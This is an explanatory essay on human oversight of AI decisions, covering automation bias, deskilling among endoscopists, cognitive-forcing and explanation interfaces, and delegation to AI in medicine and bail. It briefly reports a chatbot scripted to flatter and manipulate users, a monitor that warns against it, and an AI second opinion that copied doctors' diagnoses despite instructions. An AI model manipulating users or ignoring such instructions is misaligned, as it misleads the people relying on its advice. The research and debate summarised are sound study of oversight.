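In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians trained in AI literacy still scored 14 percentage points lower when the AI gave them faulty advice. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that bad information from any source has this effect. If they are right, a mistaken colleague or an outdated textbook would mislead doctors in the same way, and the finding would be weak evidence about AI in particular.

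Testing their objection requires giving people the same wrong advice and changing only where they think it came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. Every teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade and could correct the grade. Some were told that a fellow teacher had given it, and others that an AI system had. The grade was too harsh for some teachers and too lenient for others.

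The label made no difference for lenient grades, as Zwaan and colleagues would predict, but teachers were less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from AI. The resulting unfairness, measured from their final marks, was 22% greater. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Megalokonomou's explanation that people see an AI's strictness, but not its leniency, as a sign of competence. The experiment provides stronger evidence for the difference than for the reason behind it.

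Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees, and those who called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. An employer might well choose someone with these traits to supervise an AI system. Distrusting AI did not help much either. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) suggests that what people say about AI can be a poor guide to how they treat its output.

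Attitudes to AI did matter in an experiment on faces. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was real or made by AI, with guidance that supposedly came either from people or from AI. The guidance was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among people who thought it came from AI, those with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from AI-made ones. Trust in other people made no difference among those who thought the guidance came from humans.

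So Zwaan and colleagues are partly right. Some of the harm comes from the bad advice itself, and some depends on people believing that a machine produced it. The 1992 flight simulation also suggests this, since three times as many pilots made the error with the automated checklist as with the traditional one. The distinction matters to a hospital choosing between an AI system and a second human opinion, but less to one that wants to know whether its doctors will catch the AI's errors. Those errors go uncaught even if the doctors would have accepted the same bad advice from a colleague.

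People can also fail by rejecting good advice. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided it afterwards, even though it still outperformed them. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Warning staff that the AI makes mistakes might only lead them to reject good advice instead of accepting bad advice, because a general warning does not tell them which answers are wrong.

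### Skill after months of relying on AI

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the machine well enough to notice its mistakes. *Deskilling* is losing that ability after a period of relying on the machine. Bainbridge predicted it from what psychologists knew about memory and practice. The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

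*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. Because the software was on for some days and off for others as part of a larger trial, the study could compare examinations done without AI in about the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

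Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients on days when it was off. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger.

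Marcin Romańczyk, who led the research, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, and it had no control group of clinics that never introduced it, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was to blame.

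The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

The doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. These results do not show that the doctors were missing more of them, but advanced adenomas are too uncommon for the results to rule out a meaningful decline in detection.

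Even if AI caused the fall, the effect may be closer to complacency than to "deskilling". Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. They might have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and kept waiting on days when it was off. That habit would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. One of the letters the journal published in response cites an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image while AI was helping them.

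In another of those letters, which has the same title as the original paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation" as an explanation. If the software reliably spots growths, a doctor might sensibly put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. On this view, a decline without AI is a predictable downside of a better division of labour, and becomes dangerous only if a hospital does nothing to preserve the skills it needs when the AI fails or gives misleading results. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors' other work improved, so their data cannot show whether this explanation is right.

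A longer study found no decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, from October 2025, describes research by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at a single centre for three years and covered more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at it, even without the software. The weaker doctors' performance did not change. The study was also observational, it included no beginners, and some of its authors had helped to develop the software.

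The two results may both be right. Doctors might become careless in the first months and recover, or doctors at one centre might have learned from the software while those at the others relied on it to find adenomas for them. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses and asked for proper trials. They also raised the possibility that existing trials overstate AI's benefit. In 20 randomised trials, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by an average of 8.1 percentage points over unaided doctors. If those unaided doctors had already grown used to AI, they may have done worse than they once did, and part of the 8.1 points would only make up for that decline.

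These colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors performed with the software off. A supervisor has to notice growths that the software misses while it is running, and none of the studies tested that. But both tasks draw on the same ability, since doctors have to find any growth the software doesn't mark without its help.

The risk may be greatest for people who learn their trade with AI from the start. The Polish doctors had built their skills over almost three decades on average, whereas trainees have yet to build any. Bainbridge worried about such a generation, and suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend much the same for doctors, with scheduled periods of work or simulation without AI. They also recommend recording doctors' performance with and without AI separately, since results with AI can hide a decline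 in skill.

### Oversight in name only

These findings count most against nominal oversight, in which a person formally approves each decision but lacks the time, information or practice to reject a bad one. A hospital with this kind of oversight still pays for the doctor's time, and may take risks it would avoid if it knew that nobody was really checking.

Supporters of delegation can argue from this that the hospital should openly let the AI decide and spend the doctor's time on patients or on testing the system. Supporters of better tools can argue that the job was badly designed. In most of these experiments, people saw a finished answer before forming their own, and many never found out whether it was right. Both sides can cite Shaw and Nave, who found that adding rewards and feedback doubled the share of wrong answers people overruled, but only to 42%.

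A hospital can find out whether it has real oversight by testing it. Suppose it takes 1,000 past cases with known outcomes, on which the AI made 10 errors, and asks its doctors to review the AI's answers as they normally would:

| Reviewer | AI errors caught | Right answers overruled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Suspicious but undiscriminating | 8 | 50 | 52 |
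| Discriminating | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Testing doctors on past cases is safer than planting errors in live work. Bainbridge warned that operators who meet artificial failures will stop trusting the machine, and a planted error that nobody caught could reach a patient. But doctors who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, so the hospital should compare the result with how often they overrule the AI on an ordinary day.

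The first reviewer doesn't improve accuracy, and the second lowers it. Only the third gives the hospital a reason, on accuracy alone, to keep a person in charge of every case, and the hospital must still decide whether preventing five errors is worth the time it takes to review 1,000 answers. Different interfaces might help some reviewers of the first two kinds perform like the third. The law may also require a reviewer whatever the test shows.

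## Can better interfaces make people judge for themselves?

A reviewer may approve everything because the software presents finished answers, and accepting them is the quickest way to complete the task. Some designers have tried to make wrong answers easier to spot. Others make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, or have the AI offer something other than a single answer.

### Explanations that are easy to check

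Many AI systems give an explanation with each answer. A lending system might list the facts that counted most against an applicant, and an imaging system might highlight part of a scan. If the explanation looks wrong, the user can reject the answer.

Adding an explanation to an AI's answer helps people very little on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the experiments on AI systems that explain their answers. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people without AI. But in a comparison covering 7,706 participants, they did only slightly better than people who saw the answer without the explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average.

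*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for the disappointing results. Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. In many experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. To check an answer about a passage of text, for example, people had to read an explanation about as demanding as the passage. Many accepted the answer without checking it.

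Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

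In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the route was highlighted. Mazes of that size are hard to solve, but following a marked route is much easier than finding one. The researchers also varied how hard the explanation was to follow, from written directions to a line that changed colour after crossing a wall. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

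An explanation is therefore most useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify, like the penicillin allergy listed with a page number. But in the maze experiments, every wrong answer came with a visible error. Real systems lack that advantage, since an AI system that misreads a scan may highlight a plausible part of it.

Explanations can also have side effects. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's advice, with or without an explanation. Their analysis suggests that making the system more transparent directly reduced how often people gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. But people who found the system transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more correct judgments. The evidence for this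 harmful effect is weaker because the researchers assigned explanations at random but could not assign trust or feelings of responsibility.

### Thinking before the answer appears

*Cognitive forcing* is an interface step that makes a person think before accepting AI advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI in *To Trust or to Think*.

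They showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked without it, and some saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
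- **Update:** participants made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
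|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, though people who never saw the AI's suggestion still did much better on those questions. Forcing did not improve overall accuracy. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and we can infer from the figures that people got about 67% of those right with forcing and 72% without it. Forcing evidently led people to reject some good advice as well as bad.

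Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, although both differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, the people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that picks the interface its staff prefer might therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* includes a prediction that professionals in medicine or law may accept the extra effort, while people doing routine tasks will usually abandon a system that demands it.

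The gains were also larger among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the replacement ingredient, from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

### Later tests of forcing

Language models now often write a plan before carrying out a request, and a user can approve a bad plan as easily as a bad answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on such plans with 214 people doing writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, for example that people who write reviews are typical of all customers. A second group had to say how the result would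 change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Adding the second exercise brought no further benefit. Users nevertheless thought imagining a different step was more helpful, so their preference again did not match what worked best.

Another approach gives people only part of an explanation, so they have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected errors in short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the maze results, because hiding part of an explanation that is easy to check makes checking harder.

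*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with recommendations from a biased AI. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias's influence, and the failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

One possible reason is that a pause gives people time to think but no new facts. Looking at a meal for another 30 seconds might help someone notice the bread. But someone who rereads a description of a person in crisis may find nothing that shows whether that person will become violent, and may fall back on the recommendation or a stereotype.

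Changing the advice itself worked better in a similar task. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men having a mental health emergency, then chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The men's race and religion were randomly varied. Biased AI recommendations swayed people's decisions. When the AI only flagged a case, without recommending what to do, people had to decide for themselves what the flag meant for their choice, and their decisions stayed unbiased.

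### Two opinions and a comparison

Doctors often ask a colleague for a second opinion and then discuss where they disagree. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built software that imitates this. The doctor and the AI each assess a case. The AI then makes a table showing the possible diagnoses, who proposed each one, and what supports or contradicts it. The doctor can question the AI further.

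Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Random assignment determined whether each doctor saw the AI's assessment first or wrote their own before seeing it. Graders who did not know who had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

| Who assessed the case | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with usual resources, no AI | 75% |
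| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 90% given earlier for the AI alone comes from the paper's abstract and matches the AI's median score of 89.5%. The trial shows that doctors did better with the AI than without it, but not that they did better than the AI alone. Much of the gain came from doctors getting fewer very low scores, which matters in medicine because the worst assessments can do the most harm. After doctors consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

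The theory behind cognitive forcing predicts that doctors will do better if they commit to their own view before seeing the AI's, but they did not. The overall difference of 3 points between the two orders could be due to chance, though doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The AI's second opinion may have been less useful because it was less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had already seen them, but only 3% of the time when it had not. This happened despite instructions to disregard the doctor's view. A doctor who types in a diagnosis and asks a chatbot for a second opinion may mostly get the same diagnosis back. Software could prevent this by having the AI complete its assessment before it receives the doctor's.

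The trial does not show whether the comparison table helped, because no group received the AI's assessment without access to the table. Everett and colleagues point to an earlier trial with the same cases, in which an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve doctors' scores. But 32% of the doctors in that trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, so experience may explain some of the difference. The table also did not appear in 10% of the cases that the doctor assessed first. The AI was a version of GPT-4, which current models far surpass.

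### Choosing from a shortlist

An AI can rule out the worst options and leave the person to choose among the rest, instead of naming one option. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) tested this on 1,600 people playing a game about controlling a wildfire. At each turn, the player chose a burning tile on a map. The software faded the tiles it had ruled out and did not let the player select them.

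The AI gives every available tile a score, scaled so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. After a small random adjustment, it keeps the tiles whose scores fall within a set distance, ε, of the best. Suppose four tiles score 1.00, 0.93, 0.88 and 0. Ignoring the random adjustment, an ε of 0.10 leaves the player two tiles, and an ε of 0.15 leaves three. If ε is 0, the AI makes the choice, and if it is 1, the player can choose any tile. Straitouri and colleagues developed a method for finding the best ε by trying different values on people and measuring how well they scored.

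Players with the shortlist scored about 30% higher than players without it, and more than 2% higher than the AI playing alone. This is complementarity, although the AI alone did much better than unaided players. Players with the shortlist did not need to work out when to trust the AI, because the software had already set how much choice they had.

A shortlist also limits how much a person can correct. Suppose an AI system's first choice is right in 85 of 100 cases, and its top three options include the right one in 97. To beat the AI, a doctor choosing from the three must pick correctly in more than 85 of those 97 cases, or about 88%. In the other three cases, the doctor cannot be right. Ruling out an option is also a delegated decision, because no person reviews it. If the AI has missed an allergy, the only safe drug may be one the doctor cannot select.

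The size of the list needs testing with the people who will use it. When Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, people corrected fewer of its errors than they did without help. The wildfire software differed because people had to choose from the options it allowed, and the researchers looked for the amount of choice that gave the best results. A hospital could look for the best amount of choice only for decisions that it makes often and whose results it can measure.

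### Warnings

An easier remedy is to tell people how often the AI is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments in which people classified images of fictitious tissue samples. They used a simple rule, such as that a patient had the disease if the sample had more dark cells than light ones. Participants classified 60 samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors, then another 25 alone.

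In the first experiment, people who heard that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its wrong suggestions than people who heard that it was right 80% of the time. They were also less likely to repeat its errors after the AI was removed. A general warning about AI errors and bias helped in the second experiment, but in the third, people who received a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

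A warning could help here because people could see the answer for themselves once they looked. It protects people less when they have no independent way to judge the case. The wording may not always matter. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people were less likely to accept an AI's advice after seeing figures about its accuracy, whether the figures emphasised its successes or its errors.

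A warning might work better if it appeared only when something was wrong. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation, and in some groups an animated dog warned the user as soon as the program detected manipulation. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with them.

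Another group saw the same warnings but had to write a reply each time. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, a rate not clearly different from that of either other group. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce the rate. The experiment does not support the idea that more effort brings more protection, but with only 30 people in each group, it could have missed modest effects. The choices also had no real consequences.

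This kind of warning depends on a second system, the monitor, that can detect the chatbot's failures. In the experiment, the monitor agreed with the script about 80% of the time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that a monitor that warns people away from one recommendation could steer them towards another, so they want independent audits of both the monitor and the chatbot.

### Evidence instead of an answer

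Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that most of these designs are wrong to start from the AI's recommendation. Cognitive forcing may delay or hide the recommendation, but the information it provides is still about that recommendation, so it gives people little help with any other option.

When a patient has chest pain, an AI system that recommends treatment for a blood clot in the lungs might explain only which findings suggest a clot. A doctor who suspects a heart attack would then have to work out alone which findings support that diagnosis.

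Miller proposes that the AI provide evidence for and against each option the person is considering, without recommending one. A doctor, for example, could ask about a clot, a heart attack and a muscle strain, and see what in the chart supports or contradicts each. The AI gathers and analyses the information, and the doctor makes the choice.

The paper proposes a design but does not test it on users. The closest evidence among the experiments described here comes from the trial that gave doctors a table of findings for and against each diagnosis, but the AI in that trial also gave its own ranking. Miller's design also leaves people to combine the evidence themselves, which Dawes found they do badly. The design seems best suited to unusual cases where no good formula exists, or where the doctor knows something that is not in the chart.

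The AI still selects the evidence, so the doctor may not notice an omission, as with a summary. Reading about three diagnoses also takes longer than reading about one.

### Deliberation costs attention

People turn to AI because they have too little time, but many of these interfaces make decisions take longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors spent an average of 10 to 12 minutes on each case, even though they received the history, examination and test results in a short written description. An emergency doctor has twenty minutes to gather that information and make a decision.

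Friction can also lose its effect when it is added to every case. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people get used to repeated warnings, although varying how the warnings look can slow this. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, cites research suggesting that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse in some settings, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A doctor who has to answer the same question about hundreds of scans will probably start clicking through it without thinking.

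Buçinca and colleagues' results give a rough idea of when the effort pays. For the choice of ingredient, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If *e* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, forcing improves accuracy overall when

19*e* > 5(1 − *e*), or *e* > 5/24, which is about 21%.

Their AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above this threshold, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Many current systems are wrong far less often on the tasks people give them. On those tasks, adding friction to every case would probably lower accuracy as well as waste time.

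The alternative is to add friction only where the AI is likely to be wrong. Take again the doctor with eight hours to check 400 scans, 20 of which the AI has misread. Suppose that a forcing step takes 30 seconds and has the same effects on accuracy as in the meal experiment:

| Scans with a forcing step | Added time | Extra AI errors corrected | Extra right answers rejected | Net change in correct answers |
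|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 200 minutes | 3.8 | 19.0 | −15.2 |
| 40 flagged scans, including 16 of the AI's errors | 20 minutes | 3.0 | 1.2 | +1.8 |
| 40 scans at random, including 2 of the AI's errors | 20 minutes | 0.4 | 1.9 | −1.5 |

The figures would differ for radiologists, but the pattern would hold wherever forcing people to judge for themselves makes them reject some right answers. Good flags keep most of the benefit in a tenth of the time, because the AI misread 40% of the flagged scans. Flags that are no better than chance make results worse.

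So selective friction needs a reliable way to tell which cases need a closer look. The AI's reported uncertainty is the easiest sign to use, but it misses errors made with high confidence, which also caused the routing systems described earlier to fail. Disagreement between the doctor and the AI is another possible sign, but using it requires the doctor to judge every scan before seeing the AI's answer, which saves no time. A hospital can also choose cases by what is at stake, for example by requiring a second look whenever a drug could be fatal to someone with an allergy. This works even when the AI reports high confidence, as long as such cases are few.

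Users may also need different amounts of friction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, as an important difference between users when software adapts its support, because people high in it benefit more from being forced to think. Friction may therefore help least the people who most need help resisting bad advice.

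Even a well-chosen pause helps little if the doctor cannot tell what is wrong. If a flagged scan is as hard for the doctor as it is for the AI, more thought may only replace one guess with another. If the problem is a fact missing from a summary, the doctor has to go back to the full chart, which takes far longer than 30 seconds. Forcing a pause also cannot help when a decision has to take effect before anyone has time to think.

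Thinking carefully about a few cases also leaves less time for the others. If the doctor spends six minutes on each of the 40 flagged scans, the remaining 360 get 40 seconds each instead of 72. With more flags or longer checks, the doctor will eventually approve the rest without really looking at them, which delegates those decisions to the AI.

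## Where has handing over the decision worked, and where has it failed?

Organisations also delegate decisions deliberately, as when they let software adjust insulin doses or drive passengers across a city. Comparing the results is easier when we know what each organisation delegated, how it measured success, how soon errors showed, and whether anyone could undo them.

### The case for leaving doctors out

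The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and the investor Vinod Khosla argued for delegation in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that AI alone is likely to give better care than physicians, even physicians who use AI, on five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some clinical work by 2030.

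The argument has two parts. One is that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians on all five tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) give some of the results the essay relies on:

| AI system | Measure | AI alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE | Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations | 90% | 37% |
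| OpenAI's o3 | Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of them |
| GPT-4 | Median score for diagnostic reasoning | 92% | 76%, using GPT-4 |

Emanuel and colleagues also argue that once AI is reliably better than physicians, letting a physician overrule it will make care worse. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis in which adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. They also cite chess, where an unaided person last beat a computer in 2005 and, by 2017, programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of people and programs.

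Almost all the evidence for the first part comes from written cases and simulated patients. Whoever writes a case has already picked out most of the relevant facts, so these tests largely remove the problem of information overload. Some comparisons also put physicians at a disadvantage. In a test on 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

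Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is simulated. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, and mention a few recent studies in which physicians matched or outperformed AI. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates points out that newer models have since replaced those in the essay's evidence too. This probably helps the essay's forecast, since newer models tend to score higher on the same tests, but a better score on a written case doesn't show how the system would do with a real patient.

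Two of the paper's authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This gives readers reason to check which studies the paper counts, since choosing them took judgment, but it doesn't make the cited results wrong.

### What the critics dispute

The American Medical Association represents physicians, so it has an interest in the answer, and its disagreement is mostly about what medicine is. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. In his view, performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, and AI tools add to an "art". None of this rebuts the accuracy figures, because a patient might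 value a physician's presence and still be better off with the software's diagnosis.

Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on medical AI the essay criticises, has a narrower objection. In Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote him agreeing that AI will often outperform people "given a curated set of facts". But he doubted whether AI can get those facts from patients, who usually don't know which details matter. He pointed to an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a written case.

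Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople in that study were relaying someone else's symptoms. A participant might read that a patient had the worst headache of their life but tell the AI about a "bad headache", which the patient would not have done. They prefer a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI system questioned patients through an online chat and recommended treatment. Its recommendations were better than those of the physicians, who saw the patients and could read the AI's advice.

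The Zeltzer study is better evidence than any written case because the AI collected the facts itself. But as Emanuel and Baker-Butler describe it, the study compared recommendations, and does not show how patients would have fared if the AI's advice had taken effect without anyone reviewing it. The physician Sumant Ranji makes a related point in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urging caution because of medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. That field traditionally looks at the structure, process and outcome of care, and a correct recommendation is part of the process. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in a BMJ journal, accepts that AI alone can beat people using the same AI on complex reasoning tasks, and calls for studies of patients in live clinics.

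The essay is therefore a forecast about delegation. Few of its sources report what happened after a machine's decision took effect, and one that does covers a much narrower decision.

### Insulin doses, one day at a time

Many people with type 2 diabetes take a daily dose of long-acting insulin. The right dose differs between patients, so a clinician raises it in steps until the patient's blood sugar before breakfast falls within a target range. The clinician usually makes these increases at clinic visits three to six months apart.

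In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested a faster method on 32 patients. They randomly assigned 16 to usual care and gave the other 16 a smart speaker with custom software. Each day these patients told the speaker their blood sugar and how much insulin they had taken, and the software told them what dose to take next.

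| Result over eight weeks | Software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Patients who reached their blood sugar goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

Neither group had an episode of dangerously high or low blood sugar.

This counts as delegation because a new dose took effect without a person judging that day's reading. But the delegation was tightly limited. The patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the target and the rules for changing the dose. Clinicians could revise these choices, and did so for 4 of the 16 patients. The rules came from published guidelines and always gave the same dose for the same readings. AI handled the conversation, and Nayak and colleagues say they did not design the technology to let AI decide the dose independently.

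The trial is thus weak support for the claim that generative AI can manage chronic disease, although Emanuel and colleagues cite it. It fits better with the older finding that a simple rule can achieve a great deal when applied consistently. The software's main advantage was that it changed doses often. Patients who reached their goal needed about eight dose changes, which would take about two years at one change per three-monthly visit. The clinicians may have known what to do at each step but had too few appointments to do it.

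The size of the benefit is uncertain. The share of patients reaching their goal differed by 56 percentage points between the groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 to 91. Patients reported most of the data themselves, and blood sugar rose in the usual-care group, which may have exaggerated the gap.

Errors showed up by the next morning. The software cut the dose after each of the 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar. A severe episode can kill, so this approach works only if each dose change is small enough that a wrong one causes a mild episode first.

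Fast feedback doesn't guarantee a benefit. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of a more ambitious program that adapted mealtime doses to each patient with type 1 diabetes. Among the 33 people analysed, it controlled blood sugar no better than an ordinary dose calculator. Patients accepted 79% of the program's recommendations, compared with 94% of the calculator's. They could refuse a dose, so the program was decision support, and their refusals may have hidden some of its value.

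### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Soon after an arrest, an American judge may have to decide whether to release the person on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

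*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which the judge saw the assessment in some cases and not in others. In the 1,891 first arrests analysed, the judge departed from the assessment's recommendation in 30% of cases when it was not shown and 25% when it was. Seeing the assessment did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

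That error rate is hard to measure. An error here is either releasing someone who then misses court or offends, or setting bail for someone who would have caused no trouble. Only the first kind shows up in the records, because nobody can observe what a person would have done if the judge had released them. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*.

Random assignment gets round it for the comparison between a judge with the assessment and a judge without it. Take two invented groups of 1,000 people:

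| | Released, no trouble | Released, offended | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 600 | 150 | 250 |
| Judge with assessment | 610 | 145 | 245 |

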